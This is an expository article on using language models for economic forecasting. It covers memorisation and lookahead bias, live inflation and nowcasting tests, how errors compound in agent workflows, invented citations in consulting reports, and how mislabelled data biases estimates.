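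A procedure by Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, measures recall directly and then asks whether the forecasts are better where recall is stronger. They applied it to share prices. For each company and day they gave a model, Llama-3.3-70B, only the company's name, its ticker symbol and the date, and asked whether the share price went up or down. The model could answer "up", "down" or "unknown". The researchers read off the probability that the model assigned to each of these words. The recall score is

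R = P(up) + P(down)

A score near one means that the model gives an answer, and a score near zero means that it abstains. On 28 July 2020 Kodak, the photography company, announced a government loan to make drug ingredients, and the next day its shares rose by about 318%. Given only the name, ticker and date, the model assigned "up" a probability of 0.9999. A back-test that included the original headline would count this answer as a successful forecast, even though the model didn't need the headline to produce it.

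The next step is a regression of the outcome on the model's forecast F, the recall score and the product of the two:

outcome = a + b·F + c·R + d·(F × R) + error

If d is positive, the forecasts are more informative on days for which the model has stronger recall, which indicates contamination. When news headlines were used to predict next-day returns, a one-step improvement in the model's signal was associated with a return 0.21 percentage points higher. A rise of one standard deviation in the recall score increased that difference by 0.067 points, or about a third. When transcripts of company calls were used to predict investment spending, the corresponding increase was about 12%.

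The test is one-sided, so a positive d is evidence of contamination, but a d near zero does not rule it out. A high recall score can also reflect a confident but false belief. Another objection is that companies with heavy news coverage might simply be easier to predict. Gao and colleagues reply that the effect vanished in 2024, after the model's training ended in December 2023. This is reassuring, but the effect may have vanished partly because recall scores fell almost to zero that year, which left little variation from which to estimate d.

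The main obstacle for macroeconomists is a lack of data. The method compares thousands of company-days, whereas US GDP provides only four observations a year. The method also needs the model's internal probabilities, which not every commercial provider reveals.

Neither procedure measures how well the model would forecast without memorised outcomes. That requires a model whose training data doesn't include the outcome. Researchers can train a series of models on text sorted by date, so that the 2010 model's training data contains nothing from 2011. Gao and colleagues cite one such model with 4 billion parameters. These models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so their forecasting record is little evidence of how well the systems economists actually use can forecast. Researchers can instead ask a current model to forecast future events and compare its answers with the outcomes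 once they are known.

### ChatMacro: inflation forecasts without internet access

From 13 May 2024 to 30 June 2025, Alam and colleagues used a program to prompt GPT-4 Turbo every hour for forecasts of US consumer price inflation in the current month and each of the next 12. The model had no internet access. For comparison, they used the same prompt with pretend dates from January 2019 to April 2024. Their benchmark was the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland's inflation nowcast, which comes from a statistical model.

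OpenAI has given both April and December 2023 as the model's knowledge cutoff. The researchers used April, which divides the results into three periods. For the current-month estimates, the table shows each forecaster's root mean squared error in percentage points, converted from the published squared errors, and how often the forecaster got the direction of change in inflation wrong.

| Period | GPT-4 Turbo, RMSE | Cleveland Fed, RMSE | GPT-4 Turbo, wrong direction | Cleveland Fed, wrong direction |
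|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back-test before the cutoff (January 2019 to April 2023) | 0.47 | 0.31 | 24% | 18% |
| Back-test after the cutoff (May 2023 to April 2024) | 0.48 | 0.13 | 67% | 8% |
| Real time (May 2024 to June 2025) | 0.28 | 0.10 | 54% | 15% |

The model's average error, shown in the first column, was lower in real time than in the back-test, but only because inflation had become much easier to forecast. The comparison with the Cleveland Fed's forecasts accounts for this. Before the cutoff, the model's average squared error was 2.2 times the Cleveland Fed's. It was 12.8 times as large in the year after the cutoff and 7.3 times as large in real time. In real time, the model was also wrong slightly more than half the time about whether inflation would rise or fall.

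The forecasts in the middle row came from the same retrospective exercise as those in the row above, and the only relevant difference is that they were for months after the training cutoff. The model's advantage disappeared there too. So the deterioration has a good deal to do with what the training text contained and little to do with live testing itself. But the middle row covers only 12 months, and if the true cutoff was December 2023, the training text may have covered some of them.

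The longer-range forecasts had a different weakness, which was that they hardly responded to new data. In real time, the model's path for the next 12 months started at about the same level and had nearly the same shape whenever the researchers asked. This is unsurprising because the model received no new data, but a policymaker could mistake such flat forecasts for a sound view of the trend. The prompt may have contributed to the problem. It showed the required format with the example "Jan2024: 3.2%", and Alam and colleagues can't rule out that the model treated this as information.

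They also asked the model which sources each forecast relied on. It gave sensible answers, including official statistics and the International Monetary Fund, although it could not have opened any of these sources. The researchers found no significant correlation between the sources it cited and the numbers it gave.

### LiveMacroEval: sixteen indicators with web search

A newer test is more favourable to AI. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LiveMacroEval, a system in which AI agents estimate 16 US indicators every hour before their release. The indicators include GDP, payrolls, consumer prices and housing starts. The agents could search the web and ran on four models: OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3, an openly available Chinese model. The main results cover statistics released between 1 December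 2025 and 5 May 2026.

To combine 16 indicators with different units into one number, the researchers weighted each by its effect on the stock market. Suppose economists polled by Bloomberg expect inflation of 3.0%, an agent estimates 3.2%, and a typical surprise is 0.1 percentage points. The agent's estimate then implies a surprise of two units. In data from 2010 to 2025, each unit of surprise in consumer prices lowered US share futures by about 0.11%, so the agent in effect predicts a fall of 0.22%. The researchers compared such predictions with the actual price change in the 35 minutes around each release. The Bloomberg consensus implies no surprise and hence no change. With S for the sum of squared prediction errors,

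score = (S(consensus) − S(agent)) / (S(consensus) + S(agent))

An agent scores 0 if it does as well as the consensus, which is the median of dozens of professional forecasts, and 1 if its forecasts are perfect. GPT-5 scored +0.004, a statistical tie with the consensus. That is a real achievement, because the consensus is very hard to beat. The larger Qwen3 model scored −0.028, Claude Sonnet 4.5 −0.029 and the smaller Qwen3 model −0.122. A simple statistical model that used only each indicator's own past scored −0.118.

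Performance varied widely between indicators. On average, the four agents beat the consensus on industrial production, existing home sales, building permits and a survey of manufacturers. But 87% of their shortfall came from consumer prices, retail sales and the price index that the Federal Reserve targets, which are among the indicators a central bank most needs to forecast well.

Zhao and colleagues also compared the agents with nowcasts from regional Federal Reserve banks by simulating bets on Polymarket, a prediction market. Every hour, the simulation staked one dollar, at Polymarket's prices, on the range that contained the agent's latest estimate. Three of the four agents earned more on GDP than the Atlanta Fed's nowcast would have, but the New York Fed's nowcast did better than any agent. The best agent did better than the Chicago Fed's nowcast on unemployment. The Cleveland Fed's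 nowcast and the Bloomberg consensus both did better than all four agents on consumer prices.

These betting results cover two months of target periods and are weaker evidence than the number of bets suggests. GPT-5 placed 1,423 bets on GDP in the March window, but all of them depended on a single release. The main score is also sensitive to timing. When the researchers used each agent's median estimate from the day before the release instead of its last estimate, GPT-5's score fell to −0.017 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell to −0.132, below the simple statistical model's.

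Zhao and colleagues found no sign in three tests that agents with web search copy professional forecasters. The agents' last estimates were typically 0.42 of a standard surprise away from the consensus, and this gap did not close as the release approached. Their revisions were almost uncorrelated with those of the consensus and the Fed nowcasts. GPT-5's large revisions did not cluster around the times when the Fed banks updated their nowcasts. Straightforward copying would have shown up in at least one of these tests, but an agent could still borrow from commentary that the tests don't cover.

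The researchers kept GPT-5 running for five days after some data releases, and the results show how look-ahead bias can arise. Until 8 April 2026, its estimates of annual inflation in March were around 2.7%. They then jumped to about 3%, on a day with news about petrol stocks and the minutes of a Federal Reserve meeting. The official figure, published on 10 April, was 3.3%, and the estimates moved to 3.3% within a day. If someone had back-tested the same agent a week later, with web search and an instruction that the date was 9 April, its forecast would probably have been almost perfect because it could have found the published figure.

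A good live score also doesn't show that the work behind the numbers is sound. Zhao and colleagues collected GPT-5's written reasons for later nowcasts, recomputed 652 calculations in them and found that 93.4% gave the result the agent had stated. But in one example they quote, the agent starts from a first-quarter GDP of $24,066 billion and growth of 1.3% at an annual rate, multiplies the two and gets $24,379 billion for the second quarter. The multiplication is correct, but it applies a full year's growth to one quarter, and the answer should have been about $24,144 billion. The agent then "modestly" lowers its estimate to $24,050 billion because of mixed signals. That is below the first-quarter level, so the agent is now forecasting a slight contraction instead of growth. A check of the arithmetic alone would miss both the misused growth rate and the switch to a contraction.

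### Why the two live tests differ

*ChatMacro* and LiveMacroEval seem to contradict each other, but they differ in at least four respects.

| | *ChatMacro* | LiveMacroEval |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4 Turbo, announced in November 2023 | Four models from 2025 |
| Current data | None | Web search |
| Task | Inflation this month and over the next 12 months | Sixteen indicators, up to the last hour before release |
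| Yardstick | Squared error and direction, against the Cleveland Fed | Market-weighted score, against the professional consensus |

Lack of access to recent data probably explains much of the gap. By June 2025, GPT-4 Turbo was estimating inflation more than two years after its training text ended, with no way to find out what had happened since. But access alone may not be enough. When Alam and colleagues gave the model the top ten results of a web search, its forecasts moved more without necessarily becoming more accurate. Alam and colleagues don't publish the figures. This may be because a 2023 model is worse than a newer one at picking out the pages that matter.

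The tasks also differ in difficulty. LiveMacroEval starts collecting estimates in the last week of the month being forecast and scores the final estimate before the data release, when fuel prices and business surveys for that month are mostly public. *ChatMacro* averages the estimates made during the month, and its longer forecasts reach a year ahead. LiveMacroEval does not test forecasts a year ahead, on which interest rate decisions largely depend.

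Both studies found that the Cleveland Fed's nowcast beat the language models on consumer prices, the only comparison the studies share. The nowcast comes from a model built solely for this purpose, using a handful of series that include daily oil prices and weekly petrol prices. Nobody has yet tested an old and a new language model on the same releases, with and without search, so we can't say how much of the improvement elsewhere comes from the newer model and how much from search.

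The agent's design matters too. In July and August 2026, Zhao and colleagues compared an ordinary Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent with a small team in which one agent did the research and another verified it. The single agent scored −0.080 and the team scored +0.020. The team stayed closer to the consensus and correctly predicted the direction of surprises 54% of the time, compared with 38% for the single agent. Two months of releases are too few to show whether the team's advantage will last.

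### The case that language models already match professionals

Several studies report that language models forecast as well as human experts, but it is worth checking in each case whether the test period came after the model's training cutoff. In *Artificial Intelligence and Inflation Forecasts*, Faria e Castro and Leibovici (2024) found that Google's PaLM had smaller squared errors on inflation than the US Survey of Professional Forecasters in most years from 2019 to 2023. They call these forecasts "in-sample", meaning that the model may have learned about the period in training, so the result doesn't show whether PaLM was a good forecaster.

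Iadisernia and Camassa (2025) provide better evidence in *Prompting for Policy*. They had GPT-4o answer the European Central Bank's quarterly survey of professional forecasters for 50 rounds between 2013 and 2025, playing the roles of 2,368 invented experts. Each prompt included the bank's latest press release and current economic data. Over the 44 rounds up to the end of 2023, the median AI forecast and the median human forecast were about equally accurate. Nearly all of these rounds predate the model's training cutoff of October 2023, so they are weak evidence. The other six rounds are stronger evidence, and this table shows their average absolute errors in percentage points.

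| Euro area, 2024–2025 rounds | Current year: AI | Current year: human | Next year: AI | Next year: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Core inflation | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| GDP growth | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Unemployment | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The AI median was more accurate in four of the eight comparisons and the human median in two. There is no sign of the collapse reported in *ChatMacro*, which fits the view that a model does far better with current data in its prompt than without it. The prompts apparently also included the median forecasts from earlier rounds of the human survey, so the model could come close to the experts by staying near their previous median. Iadisernia and Camassa suggest testing the model without these medians in future work.

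Their paper marks every difference in win rates as significant at the 1% level, but for the last six rounds this can't be right in the usual sense. A forecaster with no real advantage would win all six rounds by luck one time in 64, or 1.6%, so even six wins could not reach that level. The percentages suggest that the test counted each invented expert's forecasts separately, but the experts were nearly copies of one another. The middle half of the AI panel's forecasts usually fell within a few thousandths of a percentage point of each other, while the human panel's typical range was 0.2 to 0.3 points. Removing the biographies from the prompt made no measurable difference to accuracy. When 2,368 such forecasts agree, they provide little more evidence than one forecast, and their agreement would badly mislead a central bank that treats disagreement between forecasters as a sign of uncertainty.

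The most careful defence of a back-test comes from Izadyar (2026), in *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability*. The study gave GPT-4o nearly 175,000 economic data releases from 1996 to 2024, each with the previous value and the consensus forecast but no date, and asked whether the news would strengthen or weaken the currency. A strategy of buying the currencies with the best news and selling those with the worst earned a Sharpe ratio, the average excess return divided by its standard deviation, of more than 0.7 a year. Most of this period lies inside the model's training data, so Izadyar ran four checks:

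- Asked to guess the year of each release, the model was right only 5.6% of the time. Random guessing among 29 years would give 3.4%.
- GPT-3.5, whose cutoff is two years earlier, did not fall behind GPT-4o in the two years that only GPT-4o had seen.
- The model showed no memory of how particular indicators had correlated with later currency returns.
- The strategy's returns were unrelated to those of a portfolio built on what the model could recall about past currency movements.

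The task also reduces the risk that the model relies on memory, because judging whether higher than expected inflation strengthens a currency depends less on knowing the outcome than forecasting the exchange rate does. The objection from *The Memorization Problem* still applies, since each check rules out only one way memory could affect the results. For example, the model may have learned from later research which kinds of news moved currencies in those years. The data run to October 2024, about a year past GPT-4o's cutoff, but with a Sharpe ratio of 0.7, it would take roughly eight years of returns to show at the usual standard of significance that the strategy makes money.

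## How does an unchecked error spread through a forecast and into other documents?

A wrong figure does little harm if it stays in a single answer, but economists put figures into calculations, use the results in forecasts and budgets, and publish reports that other people cite. How far an error spreads depends partly on whether anyone checks the figure and partly on the calculation, because some calculations shrink an error while others preserve it or add to it every year.

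### Twenty steps at 98%

Suppose an AI agent takes 20 steps to produce a briefing, such as finding a series, choosing the vintage, converting the units and estimating a model. It gets each step right with probability 0.98, and errors are independent, meaning that an error at one step makes an error at another neither more nor less likely. The chance that all 20 steps are right is

0.98^20 ≈ 0.67

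so about one briefing in three contains at least one error. Now suppose a reviewer checks every step and corrects 80% of the errors. The chance of a remaining error falls from 2% to 0.4% per step, and the chance of a flawless briefing rises to

0.996^20 ≈ 0.92

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same assumptions to work out how long a task can be. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects itself, its chance of completing the task without error falls to s after about

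H = ln(s) / ln(p)

steps. At p = 0.98, the chance falls to one half after 34 steps. With the reviewer it takes 173, so someone who misses one error in five still makes tasks about five times as long feasible.

Errors in real work are not independent, so the share of flawless briefings can be higher or lower than the formula suggests. If each of 20 steps has a 2% error rate, that share can be anywhere from 60% to 98%. It is 60% if no briefing contains more than one error, because the errors then spoil 20 × 2% = 40% of briefings. It is 98% if the errors at all 20 steps fall in the same 2% of briefings. This could happen if, for example, an agent sometimes picks the wrong country at the start and then gets every later step wrong too.

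Some errors are also caught when the code runs. If an agent misspells a variable's name, the code stops and the agent has to fix the mistake before continuing. A wrong but valid choice, such as using raw instead of seasonally adjusted retail sales, produces no such warning, so the errors that remain at the end are disproportionately ones that look fine.

The reviewer's misses may not be independent either. A second reviewer who also caught 80% of errors, independently of the first, would raise the chance of a flawless briefing from 0.92 to 0.98. But if both reviewers catch every misplaced decimal point and neither knows that US growth rates are annualized, the second adds nothing. (The same problem can arise when one language model checks another.)

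### When a model sees its own mistakes

A language model's error rate can also rise during a task. Sinha and colleagues tested this with an exercise that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

All but the smallest models were almost perfect at the first turn. But even the best model in this experiment, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, had less than an even chance of having made no errors by turn 15. A model that was right 99% of the time at every turn would have kept a better than even chance through turn 68.

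One possible reason was the length of the conversation, which is known to reduce accuracy. The other was that the model was imitating its own earlier mistakes. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, the smaller models were less accurate than at the start, so length mattered. But accuracy fell further as the researchers inserted more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters handled a long error-free history almost perfectly but still got worse when the history contained mistakes.

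In the arithmetic above, self-conditioning increases the number of errors in runs that already contain one, but it doesn't change the chance of a flawless run, which has no mistakes to imitate. Correcting an error early therefore helps more than correcting it late, provided the wrong answer is no longer in the agent's context. When Sinha and colleagues let a model see only its most recent turns, it stayed accurate for longer. This works for a running total, because the model needs only the last value, but an agent writing a report on ten countries still needs its work on the first nine when it reaches the tenth.

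Models trained to reason before answering did much better. At turn 100, the Qwen3 reasoning models were equally accurate whatever share of the earlier answers in the history was wrong, even when all of them were. Their written reasoning didn't refer back to those answers, which may be why. Another test measured how many additions leading models could do in one turn while getting the final total right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Without written reasoning, none of the models tested managed more than six.

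Asking a model to recheck its own work was less successful. One family of models improved at first, but rechecking made the conversation longer than the models could handle. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while rechecking.

Self-conditioning may still matter, even though reasoning models overcame it in this exercise. Adding numbers has one correct procedure, but an agent that misjudges which inflation measure a committee wants may reason carefully from that mistake for the rest of the task. Sinha and colleagues also read records of failed runs on three more realistic tests for agents and estimated that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, though they acknowledge that such classifications are subjective. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones can probably manage longer chains.

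### Errors that fade and errors that stay

The economics of the calculation also affects what happens to an error. The AR(1), the simple benchmark that predicts each value from the one before, has this forecast for h periods ahead:

forecast = μ + φ^h × (latest value − μ)

Here μ is the long-run average and φ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how slowly the series returns to it. Such a series is stationary, meaning roughly that it keeps fluctuating around the same average. If the latest value is wrong by d, the forecast is wrong by φ^h × d, which shrinks towards zero as h grows.

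Suppose an analyst in December 2026 uses the superseded estimate of 3.4% for US growth in the third quarter instead of 4.3%. If φ is 0.3, the forecast for the fourth quarter will be 0.27 percentage points too low and the next one 0.08 points too low. By the middle of 2027 the error will be negligible. In a more persistent series, with φ at 0.9, two-thirds of the initial error would remain after a year.

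The error in the level of GDP does not fade. Because the growth rates are annualized, the error in third-quarter growth makes the analyst's figure for GDP that quarter about 0.22% too low. The low growth forecasts for the following quarters add another 0.09%. After that the growth forecasts are right, but every forecast of GDP remains about 0.3% too low. A reader who looks only at the growth rates for 2028 would find nothing wrong.

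Mistakes with units can do more damage. In LiveMacroEval, a GPT-5 agent applied a full year's growth to a single quarter. If a finance ministry used the resulting figure as its starting point, its GDP forecasts would be 1% too high in every later year, even if its growth rates were correct.

An error in the long-run average, unlike one in the starting value, affects later quarters more than earlier ones. The share of the error that enters a forecast h quarters ahead is 1 − φ^h, which rises towards 100%. At φ = 0.9 the share is 10% in the next quarter and 34% after a year, while at φ = 0.3 it is already 70% in the next quarter. For a budget that covers several years, the long-run growth assumption usually deserves a closer check than the latest data point.

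This example uses made-up numbers. A ministry forecasts that nominal GDP, which includes inflation, will grow by 2.5% a year, but it grows by 2.0%. GDP starts at 100, revenue is always 30% of GDP, and the ministry fixes its spending in advance.

| Year | Forecast GDP | Actual GDP | Overstatement | Missed revenue, % of GDP | Running total, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102.5 | 102.0 | 0.5% | 0.15 | 0.15 |
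| 2 | 105.1 | 104.0 | 1.0% | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 107.7 | 106.1 | 1.5% | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 110.4 | 108.2 | 2.0% | 0.59 | 1.48 |
| 5 | 113.1 | 110.4 | 2.5% | 0.74 | 2.22 |

By the fifth year, the forecast overstates GDP by about 2.5%, and the missed revenue adds up to about 2.2% of GDP before interest. The debt ratio is higher than planned because debt is higher and GDP is lower. If debt started at 60% of GDP and the ministry planned a balanced budget every year, it would expect a ratio of 53.0% after five years and end up with 56.5%.

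Real ministries limit the damage by updating their forecasts, but correcting the level of GDP doesn't fix a wrong growth assumption. If this ministry restarted from actual GDP each year and adjusted its spending, but kept assuming 2.5% growth, its error would still be about 0.15% of GDP a year, or 0.7% over the five years.

Comparing the forecast with outcomes won't reveal the problem with the assumption quickly either, because a miss of half a percentage point is common in any one year. If annual growth misses normally have a standard deviation of one point, an average miss of 0.5 points would take about 16 years to reach twice its standard error, the usual threshold for concluding that it isn't just chance. The ministry would do better to check where the 2.5% came from than to wait for the outcomes.

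### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

A false statement in a document stays there until someone checks it, which can take a long time. In the best-documented case, Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte in December 2024 to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the rules and computer system the department uses to penalize welfare recipients who fail to meet their obligations. The contract was worth about A$440,000, and Deloitte's final report was dated 4 July 2025.

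Seven weeks later a journalist sent the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations a list of suspected errors, which the department has since released with other papers. The report attributed two books to Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the University of Sydney, who confirmed that neither existed. It also cited an article by Carolyn Adams that nobody could find. It cited a real article by Terry Carney under an invented title, to support a point about modular system design that had little to do with the article's argument. The report also misdescribed a Federal Court case and included an invented quotation from the judge, whose surname it misspelled, according to The Nightly's *Law lecturer Christopher Rudge slams Deloitte's government-funded report written with AI*.

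Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the same university, discovered the errors. He first noticed one of the supposed Burton Crawford books, because he had never heard of it and its title was outside her field. Castanet's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors* says that he found up to 20 errors and alerted the press. He considered the invented quotation more serious than the false references, since Deloitte's report was in effect an audit of whether the department was complying with the law.

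Deloitte explained the cause in a letter of 2 September, later released by the Department of Finance. Its team had used AI tools just before delivery for two publishing tasks. One was to shorten an existing summary of the court case. The other was to "complete and format" the draft citations according to a style guide, for which staff gave the tool the full list of sources. Staff then reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. (The department had separately agreed to the use of a language model for analysing computer code, which nobody has linked to the false references.)

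This explanation accounts for invented titles better than for the misuse of Carney's article, since a tool that only formats citations shouldn't change what a source is cited for. Rudge said that in the corrected version, which the department published on 3 October, Deloitte had often replaced one false reference with several real ones. This suggested to him that the original claim had never been based on a particular source, according to Graphic Online's *Deloitte to pay money back after using AI to write $440,000 report*. Karp, of the *Australian Financial Review*, found new citation errors in the corrected version and spoke to two academics who questioned whether their work was relevant to the claims it was now cited to support. The department replaced the report again on 3 February 2026, according to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework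 Assurance Review* (2025) page.

Deloitte and the department both maintained that the findings and recommendations were unaffected. That may well be true of the parts based on analysis of the computer system. But the department told Deloitte that the errors risked undermining the credibility of the analysis, and complained that staff had described them as poorly transcribed citations without mentioning AI. In its September letter, Deloitte said that staff had reviewed the output in line with company policy, but in a letter of apology on 14 October it accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025).

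Deloitte refunded about 22% of its A$440,000 fee, but press accounts of the amount differ. *South Africa Joins Growing List of Governments Embarrassed by AI Hallucinations* puts the refund at $290,000 out of $440,000, while Raconteur's *AI hallucinations pose serious questions for professional services* mentions "a partial refund of A$440,000". In its letter of 8 September, the department demanded the final instalment of A$97,587.11, including tax, and a spokesperson later told CFO Dive that Deloitte had refunded over A$97,000, or about US$63,000. Castanet gives US$290,000 as the equivalent of the whole A$440,000, so someone probably mistook the converted fee for the refund.

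There is no evidence that AI was involved in this mix-up, but it is a good example of how a wrong number spreads. Each figure is correct for something, and the mistake is in what the number is said to describe. Both articles warn readers about unchecked AI content.

Deloitte faced consequences beyond the refund. By December the finance department was reviewing the firm's status as an approved government supplier, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025). Finance officials told a Senate hearing that they had learned of the errors from the media, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025).

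### Newfoundland and South Africa

Similar errors appeared in a health workforce plan that Deloitte wrote for Newfoundland and Labrador, Canada. The plan cost C$1.6 million and contained at least four invented citations, according to Raconteur. Some credited real researchers with studies that didn't exist, as Paoli (2025) reports in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*. This makes the invention harder to spot, because a reader who looks up the researcher will find a real expert. Deloitte reissued the plan with corrected citations.

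South Africa went further and withdrew its draft national AI policy in late April 2026. According to a civil rights group, at least six of the draft's 67 sources were invented. Solly Malatsi, the minister in charge of the policy, said the most plausible explanation was that somebody had included AI-generated citations without verifying them. He promised consequences for those responsible for drafting and quality assurance. The errors came to light before the policy took effect.

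### Are 2% of citations in SSRN papers invented?

Raconteur also cites a study finding that 2% of all citations in papers on the Social Science Research Network (SSRN) are hallucinated. SSRN is an online repository where economists, lawyers and others post working papers, usually before peer review. The study, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), who are not the LiveMacroEval team, checked 111 million references from SSRN and three other repositories. It estimated that 1.91% of SSRN references were hallucinated in August 2025. That figure covers only one month, and the rate would be much lower for papers from before 2023.

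The 1.91% figure for fake references is an estimate, not a count of fakes identified one by one. The researchers searched for each title in two large bibliographic databases, used a language model to remove items that weren't academic works, and looked up the rest in Google Scholar. Some genuine references fail such a search because of odd formatting or gaps in the databases. The share of references that could not be found was stable until late 2022 and then rose sharply, which the researchers attribute to language models. Across subfields of arXiv, a repository for physics, mathematics and computer science, the increase tended to be larger where the writing showed more signs of AI use (a correlation of 0.44).

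The method is sensible, but it misses some errors, such as a real title with the wrong authors. It would also count any other change since 2022 that made references harder to match. The SSRN figure seems less solid than the study's size suggests. The researchers estimate that the 1.91% corresponds to 767 invented references in August 2025, which implies only about 40,000 references that month. At the repository's average of 64 references per paper, that is roughly 630 papers.

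Zhao, Wang and colleagues conclude that invented references are spread thinly over many papers, but this fits SSRN less well than the other repositories. The share of papers in which at least half the references had no match rose by 2.0 percentage points at SSRN and by less than 0.2 points at the others. If those SSRN papers have reference lists of normal length, they could account for about half of the 1.91%. In about half of the SSRN papers with invented references, the last-named author had no earlier publications. An economist who mainly reads established researchers therefore probably encounters far fewer invented references than one in 50. SSRN also covers law and the humanities, so the rate for economics alone could be higher or lower.

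Estimates of how often references are fabricated can differ greatly depending on the method. A study in *The Lancet*, described in CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, found 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million in biomedical papers, or about one in 24,000. For the same collection of papers, Zhao, Wang and colleagues estimated a rate of 0.27% in August 2025, or one in 370. The *Lancet* figure is an average that includes earlier years, when there were fewer fakes. It also covers only references with an identifier from PubMed, the biomedical database, according to Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University. An invented paper has no identifier of its own, so the study probably missed many fakes.

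### Do invented sources mislead later readers and models?

Invented references can survive review. Zhao, Wang and colleagues took 2,241 biology preprints with references they could not match to any database record, and checked the published versions. They found that 85.3% of those references were still there. Some will be genuine works that the databases lack, and nobody has run the same test on economics journals, but the result suggests that referees and editors rarely look up references.

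A false reference can survive without anyone relying on it. The study's evidence from Google Scholar comes closer to showing reliance. Google Scholar creates entries even for works found only in other papers' reference lists, and a growing number of unmatched references already had such an entry. A careful reader who checks the title there will find what looks like confirmation. The study's own method has the same weakness, because it accepts a reference as real if several papers consistently cite the same title, and so would miss an invented source that enough authors repeat.

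However, a reference may be repeated because one author copied it from another, or because both asked a language model about the same topic and received the same plausible title. Only the first would mean that a published error had misled a later author, and the study doesn't distinguish between them. Tay warns that when literature reviews repeatedly summarize one unreliable paper, it could become part of a field's apparent consensus. This concern is reasonable, but he presents it as a risk rather than a measured effect.

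The evidence about language models is weaker still. Zhao, Wang and colleagues argue that future models will learn the references that current models invent, because developers train models on the same repositories, but they don't test this. In June 2026, the accounting firm KPMG withdrew a report on the benefits of AI. GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, said that only five of the report's 45 citations were accurate and worried that language models were now citing it (described in Hale, 2026, *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...AI hallucinations*). A model that searches the web could retrieve such a report, but it is unknown whether this happens often enough to affect anyone's economic analysis.

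### Why most known cases concern citations

The KPMG report also contained false case studies of how the Swiss bank UBS and Britain's National Health Service used AI, according to The Irish Times' *KPMG the latest firm to be caught out using AI* (2026). The newspaper pointed out that other organizations use such reports to justify their own positions, though it named none that had used this one. The documented harm in all these cases consists of refunds, withdrawn or reissued reports, damaged reputations, and scholars credited with work they never did. No one has shown in any of these cases that a government made a worse decision because of an invented source, or that a false figure from a language model entered an official forecast.

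This is weak evidence that forecasts are free of such errors. Anyone can search for a book to check whether it exists, and its supposed author can deny having written it. An outsider would need the data, the code and a lot of time to find that a model used the wrong data vintage or an unsuitable growth assumption, and institutions often publish only the result. Even among citation errors, the known cases are probably the ones that are easiest to detect. A researcher interviewed in Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) considered inaccurate or biased AI citations of real works a bigger problem than fabricated references, and said nobody could yet detect them reliably.

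The closest example involving numerical errors comes from New Zealand. In September 2026, Wellington mayor Andrew Little claimed that AI had written large parts of a $435,000 Deloitte report on the city council's staffing. According to *Wellington Council's $435K Deloitte Report Had AI Writing* (Cross, 2026), the report's errors included double-counted staff and $21.5 million in overstated expenses. Cross writes for a small AI news site, and even if the account is accurate, it is not clear that AI caused the numerical errors, since people also double-count staff in spreadsheets. The report's fine print included a warning that its assumptions needed validation and that nobody should rely on it for decisions.

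## What goes wrong when AI classifies the data or runs the whole study?

Economists often have to turn text into data before they can analyse it. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether bond yields rise more after central bankers give hawkish speeches, which favour higher interest rates, than after dovish ones, which favour lower rates. Reading 5,000 speeches would take months, so the researcher has a language model label each one and then compares the average change in yields after each type of speech. Some labels will be wrong, and how much they distort the result depends on which ones are wrong as well as how many.

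### How wrong labels change an estimate

Take 100 speeches, half of them hawkish, and suppose the model mislabels a random 10% of each kind. The group labelled hawkish then contains 45 hawkish speeches and 5 dovish ones, and the group labelled dovish contains 5 hawkish and 45 dovish. If yields change by h on average after a hawkish speech and by d after a dovish one, the researcher's comparison gives

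(0.9h + 0.1d) − (0.1h + 0.9d) = 0.8(h − d)

so the estimated effect is 0.8 of its true size. Adding more speeches doesn't help, because it only makes the wrong number more precise.

The estimate shrinks further when one class is rare. If only 10 of the 100 speeches are hawkish, the same error rates produce a group labeled hawkish with 9 hawkish and 9 dovish speeches, and a group labeled dovish with 1 hawkish and 81 dovish. The estimated effect is then 49% of the true effect, even though the model labels 90% of the speeches correctly.

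Random errors make an effect look smaller, but errors that depend on the outcome can bias the estimate in either direction. Suppose tone has no effect, and yields rise after half of the hawkish speeches and half of the dovish ones. The model's training text covers what happened next, and this influences its labels. It mislabels 5 of the 25 dovish speeches that preceded a rise and 5 of the 25 hawkish speeches that didn't. Its accuracy is again 90%. But yields now rise after 60% of the speeches labelled hawkish and 40% of those labelled dovish, so the researcher finds an effect of 20 percentage points where there is none. The opposite mistakes would produce an effect of minus 20 points.

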